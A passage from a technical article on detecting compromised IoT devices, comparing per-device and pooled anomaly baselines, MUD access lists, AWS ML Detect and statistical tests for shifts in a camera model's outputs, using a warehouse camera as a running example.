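Moving a trained method to another network is harder. In *Evaluating Machine Learning-Based IoT Device Identification Models for Security Applications*, Maali, Alrawi and McCann (2025) rebuilt ten published methods and tested them on the same products in Britain and the United States. Performance fell by 7.5% to 74% when a method was trained in one country and tested in the other. Device behaviour also differed between the countries. A Google Home Mini, for instance, contacted time servers 37 times a day in Britain and 97 times a day in the United States.

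Identification also gets worse over time. One method in the study held its score of 0.87 (out of 1) for three weeks but had dropped to 0.37 after a year. The largest fall Maali and colleagues report over a year is 85.9%, for a recurrent network. But that network had already lost most of its score after one week, so a year of changes in the devices can't be the main reason for the fall.

*Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (Azizi, Okui and colleagues, 2026) followed 21 device types for two years. Identification stayed reliable for six, declined for eleven, and declined and then recovered for four. The classifier began to mistake a Wansview camera for an Apple speaker. A system like DÏoT that made this mistake would compare the camera's traffic with the speaker's baseline.

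Regular retraining largely solved the problem, even when the researchers labelled only 0.1% of the new traffic with the correct device type. Their classifier's F1 score, which reflects both missed and mistaken identifications, then averaged 0.897, compared with 0.974 before deployment. Labelling a random sample worked slightly better than labelling the cases where the classifier was least confident, which gave 0.885.

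Products that the system has never seen are another difficulty. *From Flows to Functions*, an earlier study by the same group (Azizi, Okui and colleagues, 2025), identified devices by the network services they used over eight days. With 13 known types, 98% of the identifications were right on average. When the researchers added 22 unknown types, this fell to 79%, and the method could not reliably recognise nine of these as unknown. It also takes eight days, compared with 30 minutes for AuDI.

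Firmware updates can cause false alarms even when the device type has been identified correctly. If many gateways report alarms for the same device type within a short time, DÏoT can treat the change as an update, cancel the alarm and learn the new behaviour. A human expert can first check that it isn't a malware outbreak. *IoT Firmware Version Identification Using Transfer Learning with Twin Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a more direct check. When a device's behaviour changes, the system looks up whether a new firmware version exists, and if there is none, someone inspects the device.

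Identical devices behave differently in different homes because people use them differently. Meidan and colleagues trained their detector on devices outside their laboratory and tested it on an identical device inside. Its false-positive rate was 1.4%, higher than DÏoT's zero but measured on a network the model had never seen. Their system also separates rare but harmless events, such as a webcam zooming in, from truly unfamiliar ones.

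### Packets and model outputs

None of these improvements gives a header-based baseline access to a model's outputs, so the printed pattern on the warehouse wall would still go undetected. It could go undetected even if the camera uploaded a short clip of every person it detected. The clips would stop, but DÏoT scores only the packets that arrive, so the traffic would look like that of a night when nobody was there. If the model instead started detecting people everywhere, the camera would send more clips, but each upload might still follow a familiar sequence.

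The fingerprints of Arazzi and colleagues also include the values that devices send one another, which could reveal a thermometer that suddenly reports an impossible temperature. But the monitor must be able to read the messages, and a plausible wrong answer, such as "empty" for a yard with a burglar in it, is not an abnormal value.

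## One baseline for all, per class or per device: two experiments

DÏoT found that separate baselines raise fewer false alarms than a shared one, though each has less data to learn from. It tested this with only one kind of detector. In one of two later experiments, the best grouping depended on the algorithm and the data, and in the other, separate models did clearly better against some attacks.

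### Three groupings, four one-class methods

Golestani and Makaroff, in *Device-Specific Anomaly Detection Models for IoT Systems*, trained one model for all devices, one for each category of product (such as cameras or hubs) and one for each device. They tried eight algorithms. Four learned from labelled attacks as well as normal traffic. The other four were one-class methods, which learn from normal traffic only and so suit an operator who has no recorded attacks:

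- An isolation forest splits the data at random, over and over. An unusual record tends to end up alone after only a few splits.
- A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the normal records and flags whatever falls outside.
- Local outlier factor checks how crowded a record's surroundings are compared with those of its nearest neighbours. A record on its own beside a dense cluster is suspicious.
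- DeepSVDD trains a neural network to map normal records close to a single point, then flags records that land far from it.

The traffic came from two public data sets. Meidan, Bohadana and colleagues (2018) made the first, *N-BaIoT*, by infecting nine products, including doorbells, a thermostat and several cameras, with Mirai and a similar program called BASHLITE. Each of its records describes the traffic around one packet using 115 statistics, with 23 measures taken over each of five periods, from the last tenth of a second to the last minute. Neto, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023) made the second, *CICIoT2023*, by running 33 attacks in a laboratory with 105 devices. Golestani and Makaroff used 62 of those devices, in seven categories.

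| Method | N-BaIoT, one model | N-BaIoT, device models | CICIoT2023, one model | CICIoT2023, device models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 20.8% | 40.7% | 48.1% | 62.9% |
| One-class SVM | 57.4% | 61.7% | 77.6% | 59.0% |
| Local outlier factor | 99.2% | 70.8% | 69.0% | 77.4% |
| DeepSVDD | 92.1% | 88.4% | 53.6% | 74.6% |

Accuracy here is the share of records that each method classified correctly. Only the isolation forest was more accurate with per-device models on both data sets. With these models, local outlier factor lost 28 percentage points on N-BaIoT and gained 8 on CICIoT2023. For the algorithms trained on labelled attacks, the grouping made almost no difference on N-BaIoT, and the single model was better on CICIoT2023.

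The category models gave equally mixed results. With one-class methods on N-BaIoT, the two doorbells did better sharing a model, while the four security cameras did better with individual models. On CICIoT2023, the 14 cameras did better sharing a model with every algorithm tested, while the six hubs did better with individual models. Golestani and Makaroff attribute the camera result to two cameras with a lot of data. A category is also a loose grouping, since it combines cameras from different manufacturers.

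### Attack-heavy data and random splits

About 92% of the N-BaIoT records are attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would be about 92% accurate. Only the shared local outlier factor model clearly beats that, with 99.2%. If the remaining 0.8% of records were all false alarms, the model would still be flagging about 10% of normal traffic. The isolation forest's accuracy nearly doubled with per-device models, but it still found only 36% of the attack records.

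On CICIoT2023, the accuracy of local outlier factor rises with per-device models, but its F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, falls from 65.5% to 56.3%. The per-device figures are averages over the models, so a bulb with few records counts as much as a camera with many.

The NextGeneration category in that data set holds 43% of the records, and 99% of those are attacks. Separate models worked well for this category, which Golestani and Makaroff take as a sign that such models suit devices with plenty of data and one dominant kind of traffic. But Neto and colleagues use the label NextGen for Raspberry Pi computers, seven of which launched the attacks. The category has seven members, so it presumably consists of the attackers. A good result for attackers is weak evidence about how to group the cameras and plugs that an operator wants to protect.

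Golestani and Makaroff also split each device's records at random rather than by time, using 70% for training and the rest for testing. In N-BaIoT, two packets a few milliseconds apart have almost the same preceding minute of traffic, so nearly identical records must have ended up in both the training and test sets. This probably makes normal traffic look easier to recognise than it would be a month later. CICIoT2023 has only 16 hours of normal recording, too little to include a weekend.

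Meidan and colleagues had divided the same N-BaIoT traffic by time, using the earliest third for training, the next for setting thresholds and the last for testing. They also took a majority vote over 20 to 82 consecutive records, because judging each record alone falsely flagged 5% to 7% of the normal ones. Their version of local outlier factor caught nearly all the attacks, at a false-positive rate of 8.6%. Golestani and Makaroff's device models, also using local outlier factor, found 69% of attack records. Both studies trained one model per device, so the threshold and the window can matter as much as the choice of grouping.

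### Reconstruction error and two thresholds

The best detector in the original N-BaIoT study was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. It compresses the 115 statistics into about 29 numbers and then tries to rebuild all 115. Trained only on normal traffic, it learns which values usually occur together, so it rebuilds normal records well and unfamiliar ones badly. The difference between the input and the rebuilt version is the reconstruction error. With one autoencoder per device, Meidan and colleagues detected every attack at a mean false-positive rate of 0.7%.

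A Philips baby monitor had the most training data of any device but also the most false alarms. It has an intercom, motion and sound detection, and sensors for light, temperature and humidity, which may make its normal traffic hard to learn. Mixed behaviour can therefore be a problem even when a baseline covers only one device.

In *Per-Device Behavioral Anomaly Detection in IoMT Networks Using Autoencoders*, a 2026 paper for a Brazilian security conference, Limeira, Roque and colleagues trained an autoencoder for each of four cameras and another on pooled traffic from many devices. They used the University of New Brunswick's *CIC IoMT dataset 2024* (2024), or CICIoMT2024, which covers 18 attacks on 40 medical and related devices, 15 of them simulated. Each record, or flow, summarises some traffic in 28 numbers called features.

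The researchers tried two ways of turning reconstruction errors into alarms. The overall rule combines the 28 errors into one by squaring them, taking the mean and then the square root. The researchers set its threshold using extreme value theory, fitting a curve to the largest tenth of the errors on normal traffic to find the value that only 1% of normal flows should exceed. The feature rule gives each feature its own threshold, which 0.5% of normal flows should exceed, and flags a flow if any feature's error is above its threshold.

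Suppose a flow has an error of 0.05 on 27 features and 0.60 on the last. The overall error is

√((27 × 0.05² + 0.60²) / 28) ≈ 0.12.

One of the cameras, made by Owltron, had an overall threshold of 0.18, so this flow would pass. The feature rule would still flag it if the last feature's threshold were, say, 0.30.

The feature rule has 28 chances to raise a false alarm. If the errors were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.995²⁸, or 13%, of normal flows. Limeira and colleagues measured lower rates, 4.7% to 7.8% for the four cameras and 9.0% for the pooled model, presumably because large errors tend to occur together. The overall rule stayed close to its target, at 0.9% to 1.4%.

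### Four cameras and a mixed pool

| Share of flows flagged | Camera's own model, overall rule | Camera's own model, feature rule | Pooled model, overall rule | Pooled model, feature rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural attacks | 83.6% | 94.5% | 52.4% | 68.1% |
| MQTT connection floods | 91.1% | 100% | 10.3% | 86.9% |
| MQTT message floods | 94.8% | 100% | 49.5% | 86.2% |
| Network floods | 94.2% | 100% | 74.9% | 100% |
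| Normal traffic | 1.2% | 6.3% | 0.9% | 9.0% |

The behavioural attacks are four kinds of scan, malformed MQTT messages (MQTT is a messaging protocol for small devices) and ARP spoofing, in which an attacker sends false address messages to divert another device's traffic. Under the feature rule, separate models helped most against these attacks. Under the overall rule, they helped more against the two MQTT floods than against the behavioural attacks, but they still flagged 31 percentage points more of the behavioural attack flows than the pooled model did, at a similar false-positive rate. When the researchers repeated the experiment with five random splits and the feature rule, a camera's own model beat the pooled model in all 120 comparisons.

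Detection was weaker in some cases than the averages indicate. The Ecobee camera's model detected about 67% of ARP spoofing flows and the Owltron's detected 72%, whereas the Blink camera's model detected 99.7% of behavioural attack flows overall.

Grouping made little difference for network floods under the feature rule, and 128 of the 160 repeated comparisons were exact ties. Under the overall rule, the pooled model missed a quarter of the flood flows. But missing some flows matters less for a flood than for a brief scan, because a flood produces so many.

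The pool had 109,876 training flows, compared with 5,523 to 16,414 for each camera, and included devices other than the four cameras. Without a cameras-only pool, the experiment can't separate the effect of sharing a model with other cameras from the effect of sharing it with quite different products. The Blink camera had the least training data and the best results, so scarce data doesn't seem to have been the main difficulty. A test on later traffic might change that conclusion, because this study also split its flows at random.

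The choice of attacks may have favoured the separate models too. The University of New Brunswick describes the MQTT targets as simulated devices, but Limeira and colleagues tested every camera's model on all 18 attacks, including those on MQTT. A model trained on one camera might flag MQTT traffic because that camera never produces any, while a pooled model might have seen similar traffic in training. Testing each camera's model on normal traffic from other devices would show how much of the advantage comes from this.

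### Forty-five identical cameras

Fleet operators often have many units of the same product, but neither experiment tested a pool of identical units. *Detecting Anomalous Microflows in IoT Volumetric Attacks via Dynamic Monitoring* (Hamza and colleagues, 2023) tested such a pool, using 45 Cisco cameras on a university campus. Each record covered one minute of traffic. All the traffic was normal, so every flagged record was a false alarm.

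| Baseline | Normal minutes flagged |
|---|---|
| Each camera's own | 7.0% |
| One pooled from all 45 | 1.1% |
| One camera's, used for all 45 | 46.8% to 68.2% |

Pooling the cameras' training records would cut the flagged minutes for a single camera from about 100 a day to 16. The cameras clearly differed, because one camera's baseline did not work for the rest. But each camera's own 15,000 training records, which covered just over ten days, apparently missed some normal behaviour that the other cameras' records included.

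The choice of baseline matters less for a simpler device. With four TP-Link smart plugs, accuracy was 98.7% with a separate baseline for each plug, 99.1% with one pooled baseline, and at least 95.5% when one plug's baseline was used for all four.

A broader baseline might also let more attacks through. The Cisco data can't show whether it does, because they contain no attacks. The study included attacks for seven other products, and pooling raised overall accuracy for all seven, by 0.4 to 7.9 percentage points. Overall accuracy reflects both detections and false alarms, so detection could still have fallen for some products.

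Hamza and colleagues also found a way to pool with less training data. They trained a model on one camera, tested it on the next and added only the records it got wrong. For the Cisco cameras, this reached the same accuracy with 44,591 training records instead of 675,000, and adding more cameras after about 15 brought little further gain.

The most reasonable default is therefore one baseline per product, shared by all identical units. An operator should still check each unit's false alarms, because a camera in an unusual place may need its own baseline.

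### A device with no history

Suppose the warehouse operator puts a new camera above the front door. If the operator waits ten days for the camera's own baseline, the camera will have no baseline during that time, when nobody yet knows whether it is clean. Copying the back-door camera's baseline would be quick, but the Cisco results suggest that one unit is a poor model for another.

A baseline pooled from many identical cameras is a better start, though it may not fit a new camera immediately. *CyberSpec* (2022) describes a test on small computers used as radio sensors, with measurements taken from the host instead of network traffic. When every computer had contributed training data, models for a single device, for a device type and for all devices performed similarly. But when the researchers trained on five units of one type and tested on the sixth, their best method recognised only about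 80% of normal behaviour, with good results on most units and poor results on a few. With fewer than half of the units in training, the figure dropped to around 50%.

The new camera could therefore inherit the pooled baseline with a looser threshold, which the operator could tighten after a week or two of local traffic. Golestani and Makaroff suggest a similar approach, in which a model pre-trained for the device type adapts to local data, but they didn't test it. Keeping the original pooled baseline as well would be wise, in case the camera arrived with malware.

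A product that is new to the operator has no identical units to learn from. *BRIDGE and TCH-Net* (2026) notes that N-BaIoT's device models do not carry over to unfamiliar device classes. *Similarity-Based Selective Federated Learning for Distributed Device-Specific Anomaly Detection* proposes choosing similar devices automatically and combining their models. In its test, this cut the time needed to get a new device started by more than 90%.

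All of this concerns traffic and host behaviour. The front-door camera still needs its own baseline for model outputs, because those depend on the scene.

### Choosing the wrong baseline

Separate baselines help only if the detector picks the right one. Both experiments used the correct device label for every record. Limeira and colleagues point out that their ARP spoofing results therefore don't show that the system would choose the right model when an attacker fakes a device's identity.

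A device can be matched to the wrong baseline even without an attacker. In *Managing Networked IoT Assets Using Practical and Scalable Traffic Inference* (2023), a classifier identified devices from their traffic with an average accuracy of 82%. Rejecting the less confident answers raised this to 96% but also discarded many correct ones. Even so, the classifier mistook most of a Power Elec smart plug's traffic for that of a Planex outdoor camera, with fairly high confidence. Judged against the camera's baseline, the plug might raise constant false alarms. Worse, if malware made the plug upload data all day, that might look normal for a camera.

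*Anomalous Communications Detection in IoT Networks Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2019) does not need a label. It trains one autoencoder for each type of device, runs all of them on every communication and raises an alarm only if all of them classify it as abnormal. Misidentifying a plug therefore causes no problems, but a hijacked plug that behaves like a camera goes undetected, much as it would with a single shared baseline.

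An operator who installs the devices can avoid most of this guesswork by recording which product each one is. Addresses are easy to fake, so a cryptographic key is a safer way to identify a device. If the warehouse camera supports attestation, the operator could use its attestation key to select the baseline.

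## Baselines declared by the maker and baselines learned by a cloud service

An operator who knows exactly which product a camera is may not need to learn its network baseline, because the maker knows which connections the camera needs and could publish a list. Lear, Droms and Romascanu set out this idea, called Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD), in *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification* (2019), also known as RFC 8520. AWS IoT Device Defender, a service from Amazon's cloud-computing business, instead learns normal behaviour from recent data from a fleet of devices.

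### A MUD file for the warehouse camera

With MUD, a device gets its access rules like this:

1. When the camera joins the network, it sends a web address called the MUD URL, usually in the same message in which it asks for a network address.
2. The switch or router forwards the URL to a program called the MUD manager.
3. The manager downloads the maker's file and checks its digital signature. It may also ask the administrator for approval.
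4. The manager replaces general terms in the file with local addresses. For example, `my-controller` stands for the machine that controls the camera, which in the warehouse is the recorder.
5. The manager configures the nearest switch, which then blocks everything that the file doesn't permit.

A file for the warehouse camera might permit the following connections (the names and the recorder's port are invented):

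| Purpose | Opened by | Other end, in the maker's terms | Port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video and alerts | Camera | `my-controller` | TCP 8554 |
| Firmware updates | Camera | `updates.camera.example` | TCP 443 |
| Installation | Laptop | `controller`, class "installer" | TCP 23 (telnet) |
| Looking up addresses | Camera | Local name server | UDP 53 |
| Setting the clock | Camera | Local time server | UDP 123 |

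The standard permits the last two by default. Each of the others becomes a pair of rules, one for each direction. This is the outgoing rule for video:

```json
{
  "name": "video-from-camera",
  "matches": {
    "ietf-mud:mud": { "my-controller": [null] },
    "ipv4": { "protocol": 6 },
    "tcp": {
      "destination-port": { "operator": "eq", "port": 8554 },
      "ietf-mud:direction-initiated": "from-device"
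    }
  },
  "actions": { "forwarding": "accept" }
}
```

Protocol 6 is TCP. The direction line means that the recorder can answer the camera but can't open a connection to it.

The maker can't know the address of the installer's laptop, so the administrator has to add it to the "installer" class. A less careful maker might have permitted telnet from the whole local network, and then any infected machine in the warehouse could try passwords on the camera.

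This file would have blocked the download in the Edimax attacks. It also permits the update server from the first day, without needing to record an update first. A fixed list should also help against botnets that send little traffic. DÏoT mostly missed Mirai while it was waiting for commands, but a switch enforcing the list can block the first packet to an unlisted server, however rarely the malware sends one.

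Lear and colleagues describe the maker's rules as suggestions, so the administrator makes the final decision. They also exclude general-purpose computers and any device with very broad communication patterns from MUD. MUD therefore suits a camera or a factory gateway much better than a phone that transcribes speech.

### Attacks through permitted connections

A MUD file restricts where a device can connect, but not how much it sends or what the messages contain. The warehouse camera sends 600 megabytes an hour, or about 1.3 megabits a second. On a 100-megabit connection, malware could send the recorder 75 times as much traffic without breaking a rule. *PicP-MUD* (2022) points out more generally that a compromised device may still conform to its profile.

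Some attacks exploit permitted services. The direction rule applies only to TCP, so if a file permits a UDP service, an attacker may be able to use it for a reflection attack. The attacker sends the device requests with the victim's address forged as the return address, and the device sends its replies to the victim.

In *Combining MUD Policies with SDN for IoT Intrusion Detection*, Hamza, Habibi Gharakheili and Sivaraman (2018) tested MUD rules on several months of traffic from 28 consumer devices and found gaps in the protection against scans, floods, address spoofing and reflection. To close them, they sent packets that matched no ordinary rule to a conventional intrusion detection system. In *Detecting Volumetric Attacks on IoT Devices via SDN-Based Monitoring of MUD Activity*, Hamza, Habibi Gharakheili and colleagues added machine learning that monitors activity within the MUD profile.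 A detector of this kind produced false alarms in the later test on 45 Cisco cameras, even with a pooled baseline, so closing the gaps this way brings back some of the false alarms that a fixed list avoids.

The rules also depend on the camera sending the right URL. Lotto, Sciancalepore and colleagues (2026), in *FIDEM*, describe an attack in which a compromised device sends the URL of another product from the same maker, whose file is genuine but permits more than the device's own. The standard advises managers to check any device whose URL moves to a different web domain, but the attack does not trigger this check if both files are on the same domain.

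A device can instead carry its MUD URL in a factory certificate, which is much harder to fake. But Lotto and colleagues found no available implementation that supports this, and current ones rely on the insecure method. Their solution adds a cryptographic proof to the camera's request for a network address and takes about 5 milliseconds longer. In a small warehouse, the administrator could assign a fixed MUD URL to the camera's switch port.

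### Too few files from makers

The biggest practical problem is that the MUD file often doesn't exist. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found most commercial makers didn't publish one. The survey is old, but in *From Source Code to Network Profile* (September 2026), Lotto, Almenhali and colleagues still described adoption as limited, though they gave no figure. They blame the effort needed to produce accurate files. In a large company, the firmware, cloud and network teams may each know only some of a device's connections.

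People other than the maker can write the file from recorded traffic. Hamza, Ranathunga and colleagues did this for 28 consumer devices in *Verifying and Monitoring IoTs Network Behavior using MUD Profiles* (2019), and the US standards institute published a procedure for recording the traffic in *Methodology for Characterizing Network Behavior of IoT Devices* (2025). But such a file is a learned baseline in the format of a declared one. One common tool needs four to six months of traffic, according to Lotto, Almenhali and colleagues. Even then, the recording may miss a backup server that the device contacts only when the main one fails. Like other learned baselines, the file may also include an intruder's traffic.

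A missing entry does more harm in a MUD file than in an alarm system, because the switch blocks the connection. If the backup server were left out of the file, the camera could not reach it when the main server failed.

Lotto, Almenhali and colleagues propose deriving the file from the device's source code instead. Their tool, AutoMUD, uses a language model to interpret the networking code and links every rule to the lines that support it. It recovered all the expected behaviour from a code base containing curl, wget and OpenSSH, three standard networking programs. A camera's complete firmware would be a harder test. Source code also contains functions that a particular customer never uses, so the list may be broader than necessary.

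### ML Detect: a baseline from the last 14 days

ML Detect, the learning part of Device Defender, needs nothing from the maker. AWS released it in March 2021 for devices that communicate through its cloud. The operator puts devices in a group and attaches a security profile, which lists metrics and the settings for each.

ML Detect needs 14 days and at least 25,000 datapoints per metric to build its first model. It then retrains daily on the most recent 14 days of data. According to AWS, if there is too little data, it tries again every day for 30 days and then stops updating the model. A camera that reports every five minutes, the shortest recommended interval, produces 4,032 datapoints in 14 days. The warehouse would therefore need seven cameras to reach the minimum, assuming that AWS counts datapoints over the same 14 days.

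AWS's cloud measures some metrics itself, and software on the device has to report the others. AWS's *Cloud-side metrics* and AWS's *Device-side metrics* give the full lists:

| Source | Metrics that ML Detect can learn | Metrics for hand-written rules only |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Message size, messages sent, messages received, authorization failures, connection attempts, disconnects | Source address, length of a disconnection |
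| Device | Bytes in, bytes out, packets in, packets out, number of open TCP ports, number of open UDP ports, number of TCP connections | Destination addresses, which TCP ports are open, which UDP ports are open |

ML Detect can therefore learn how many connections a camera usually has, but not where they go. The Edimax download would add one connection and a little incoming data, which might not stand out. An operator could write a separate rule listing permitted destinations, much like a MUD file. That rule would raise an alarm instead of blocking the connection, and would depend on accurate reports from the camera.

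Operators can control the number of alarms in three ways:

- They can set the confidence to LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH. HIGH produces the fewest alarms. (This setting is unrelated to the confidence of the camera's person detector.)
- They can require several abnormal datapoints in a row. With reports every five minutes, a requirement of three means that an attack lasts at least ten minutes before the alarm.
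- They can suppress alarms for a metric. The default profile suppresses all of them, so an operator has to turn them on.

The AWS FAQ describes the confidence levels only in terms of sensitivity and alarm volume, and gives no detection or false-positive rates. An operator would have to measure those rates on their own fleet.

AWS's *ML Detect guide* also shows how to quarantine a device by moving it to a group whose policy denies every action in AWS's device service. This cuts the camera off from that service but not from the local network.

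### Inference counts as a custom metric

Since September 2022, ML Detect has also accepted metrics that operators define themselves, such as signal strength and processor use (AWS, 2022). AWS's *Custom metrics* doesn't mention inference counts, but an inference count qualifies because ML Detect requires only that the metric be a single number. In one walk-through, AWS sets up a similar metric, the number of processes an application has started.

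The warehouse camera would report about 3,000 inferences every five minutes, and could report mean confidence in the same way. ML Detect doesn't accept lists of numbers, so the output distribution would need three separate metrics, one each for the share of "person", "vehicle" and "empty".

Running the reporting software in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor, makes false counts harder to send. AWS recommends this on devices that have one.

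### A slow rise inside a moving window

ML Detect keeps updating its baseline because normal behaviour changes, for example with the seasons (AWS, 2020). But an attack that grows slowly enough will become part of the baseline.

Denning's test can show the effect, though AWS's models may behave differently. The warehouse camera's upper limit was 760 megabytes an hour, the mean of 600 plus four standard deviations of 40 each. Suppose the alarm needs two consecutive hours above the limit, and malware raises the hourly upload by another 5 megabytes each day.

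After two weeks of this, the mean of the previous 14 days is always 37.5 megabytes below the current average. The rise also increases the standard deviation in the window to

√(40² + 5² × 16.25) ≈ 45,

where 16.25 is the variance of 14 consecutive whole numbers. The limit therefore stays about 142 megabytes above the current average.

| Day | Average hourly upload (MB) | Mean of previous 14 days | Moving limit | Frozen limit |
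|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 600 | 760 | 760 |
| 30 | 750 | 713 | 892 | 760 |
| 60 | 900 | 863 | 1,042 | 760 |
| 120 | 1,200 | 1,163 | 1,342 | 760 |

By day 120 the malware is sending 14.4 gigabytes a day, and the moving baseline has probably never raised an alarm. A frozen reference, which the operator records once and which doesn't update automatically, would usually detect the rise after about three weeks if the hourly values follow a bell curve and vary independently.

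A baseline shared by many cameras is harder to shift. If only one of 45 cameras were compromised, its average would pass the shared moving limit on day 38. But sharing wouldn't help if a malicious update increased every camera's uploads at once.

### Firmware updates and the frozen reference

The frozen reference, however, keeps causing false alarms after the operator installs a legitimate update. Suppose new firmware improves the picture and raises the camera's average upload overnight from 600 to 800 megabytes an hour. The frozen and moving limits both start at 760, so each flags about 20 of the first 24 hours. The next day the moving limit rises to about 875 and its false alarms almost stop, but the frozen limit keeps flagging about 20 hours a day until someone replaces the reference.

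The moving baseline would adapt just as quickly if malware had caused the jump, so an operator who ignored the first day's alarms might not get any more.

It therefore makes sense to keep both baselines and treat their alarms differently. An alarm from the moving baseline is a reason to inspect the camera promptly. If only the frozen reference raises an alarm, the operator can check whether an approved update explains the change and whether the firmware hash matches. If both checks pass, the operator can record a new reference, preferably from a freshly installed camera that is unlikely to be compromised.

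AWS suggests suppressing alarms during planned updates. This avoids predictable false alarms, but an attack during that time could also go unnoticed, so the suppression should be short and cover only the metrics that the update is likely to change.

Declared baselines also need updating. If new firmware makes the camera use another cloud server, the switch will block the connection to that server until the MUD manager has the new file. Managers wait 48 hours between checks by default, and a maker can extend this to as much as a week. Makers can prevent the problem by publishing the file well before the firmware.

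New firmware can also send a new MUD URL, unless the URL is in the factory certificate, which nobody can change later. In that case the maker has to use the same file for all firmware versions, which probably means permitting connections that some versions don't need. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the MUD standard, has been working on a draft, *mud-acceptable-urls* (2024), for changing the URL securely. According to the IETF minutes, a speaker at a July 2025 meeting proposed allowing changes only to the last part of the URL.

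### ML Detect closes to new customers

AWS stopped offering Device Defender's detect feature to new customers on 31 August 2026. The change covers both ML Detect and the hand-written rules. Existing customers can keep using the feature and will get security updates, but AWS will add no new capabilities. The separate audit feature, which checks how devices are configured, is unaffected. AWS gave notice only two months earlier, on 30 June, according to its *Document history for the Amazon IoT Device Defender User Guide*.

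AWS's main documentation offers two alternatives. One is IoT Device Anomaly Detection, a sample program that operators run in their own AWS accounts. It can learn baselines from the cloud-side metrics. It trains a separate model for each metric, whereas ML Detect trains one model for the whole security profile. The other alternative is to collect device-side metrics with open-source software such as AWS IoT Device Client, Telegraf or osquery.

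Neither is a complete replacement. The sample program has no built-in quarantine, and operators have to extend it to monitor inference counts. But they can change its detection logic, so they could add a frozen reference alongside the moving baseline.

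## Testing a window of model outputs for a shift

The warehouse camera's answers and confidences vary from day to day even when nothing is wrong. A statistical test compares a window of outputs with a reference period and estimates the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

### Class shares and confidences

The chi-squared test compares how often the model gives each answer. For each class, it takes the observed count O and the count E that the reference shares predict, and adds up the scaled differences:

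X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Suppose that on weekday mornings the camera normally labels 60% of frames "empty", 30% "person" and 10% "vehicle", and the operator tests 200 new outputs.

| Class | Reference share | Expected | Observed | (O − E)² / E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.60 | 120 | 90 | 7.5 |
| Person | 0.30 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Vehicle | 0.10 | 20 | 50 | 45 |
| Total | 1.00 | 200 | 200 | 52.5 |

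For three classes, chance alone pushes the statistic above 5.99 only 5% of the time. This is the 5% critical value, and 52.5 is far above it, so the test reports a shift. Most of the total comes from the rarest class, where 30 extra outputs are a large relative change. (The calculation treats the reference shares as exact. If they came from only 1,000 outputs, a version of the test that allows for this would give 36.5.)

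The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test suits confidences, which can take any value between 0 and 1. Let F(z) be the fraction of confidences at or below z. The statistic is the largest gap between the reference and the window:

D = max |F_reference(z) − F_window(z)|, over all values of z

If 20% of 1,000 reference confidences are at or below 0.8, but 35% of 200 new ones are, D is at least 0.15. That exceeds the 5% critical value for these sample sizes, about 0.105, so this also counts as a shift.

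Both tests assume that the outputs are independent, but outputs from consecutive camera frames are not, because 200 frames cover only 20 seconds and a single parked van could appear in all of them. The operator could test one frame a minute instead, but collecting 200 outputs would take three hours and twenty minutes, and a van that stayed for an hour would still appear in 60 of the frames.

### The comparison in *Failing Loudly*

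In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways to detect a shift without knowing the correct answers. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), which each have ten classes. Their simulated shifts included noise, rotated and zoomed images, the removal of images from one class, and adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to mislead a model. Most of the shifts affected 10%, 50% or all of the relevant images. The windows held between 10 and 10,000 images.

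Even a small image has hundreds of pixel values, which makes direct comparison difficult, so most of the methods reduced each image to a few numbers before testing for a shift. The best method overall ran a separate KS test on each class probability from an ordinary classifier. Running ten tests raises the chance of a false alarm, so the researchers applied the Bonferroni correction, which required at least one p-value below 0.05/10, or 0.005, to detect a shift.

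| Data and test | Shifts detected, 200 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities, KS | 51% | 70% | 79% |
| Top answers, chi-squared | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Raw pixels, KS | 41% | 54% | 72% |
| Second classifier trained to tell old images from new | 28% | 51% | 67% |

Top answers probably did worse because they discard information. If the probability of "person" falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the top answer stays the same. An operator who can collect only one kind of output should therefore choose the probabilities.

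Detection rates varied widely between shifts. With 200 images, the probability test detected 70% of medium-sized image distortions but only 7% of cases with slight noise. It also detected 7% of cases where images of one class were missing, and that rate rose to 70% with 10,000 images.

### When outputs are enough

This approach is called black-box shift detection because it needs a model's outputs but not its internal workings. The theory comes from *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018), which covers the case where classes become more or less common but look the same as before. For example, more people might visit the warehouse without any change in how they look to the camera.

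The detector's error rates for each class then stay the same. Suppose it reports a person in 90% of frames that contain one and in 5% of frames that don't. If 20% of frames contain a person, the share it labels "person" is

0.90 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.22.

If people appear in 40% of frames, the output share becomes 0.39. Each true share gives a different output share, so any change in the true share changes the output share. The operator can also calculate the true share from the output share: (0.39 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.40.

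With more classes, the error rates form a table called a confusion matrix, and the same argument works if the matrix is invertible, meaning that no two mixtures of classes produce the same output shares. The detector can be inaccurate, though a better one needs fewer outputs to reveal a change. It must respond differently to different classes, and its training data must include every class that turns up, which isn't the case with the fox at the warehouse door.

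### Errors that cancel

If the classes start to look different, the output shares can stay the same while the detector gets worse. Suppose the detector correctly labels 1,000 frames, of which 600 are empty, 300 show a person and 100 show a vehicle. Low winter sun then produces glare and long shadows. In the next 1,000 frames, with the same true mix, the detector labels 60 person frames "empty" and 60 empty frames "person".

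The totals are still 600, 300 and 100, so the chi-squared statistic is zero, even though the detector now misses people in one frame out of five.

A KS test might still detect the shift, because wrong answers often have lower confidence, but this isn't guaranteed. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to construct a shift that leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged. They guess that such shifts rarely happen by accident, and they don't offer their method as a defence against worst-case attacks.

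### Later medical tests

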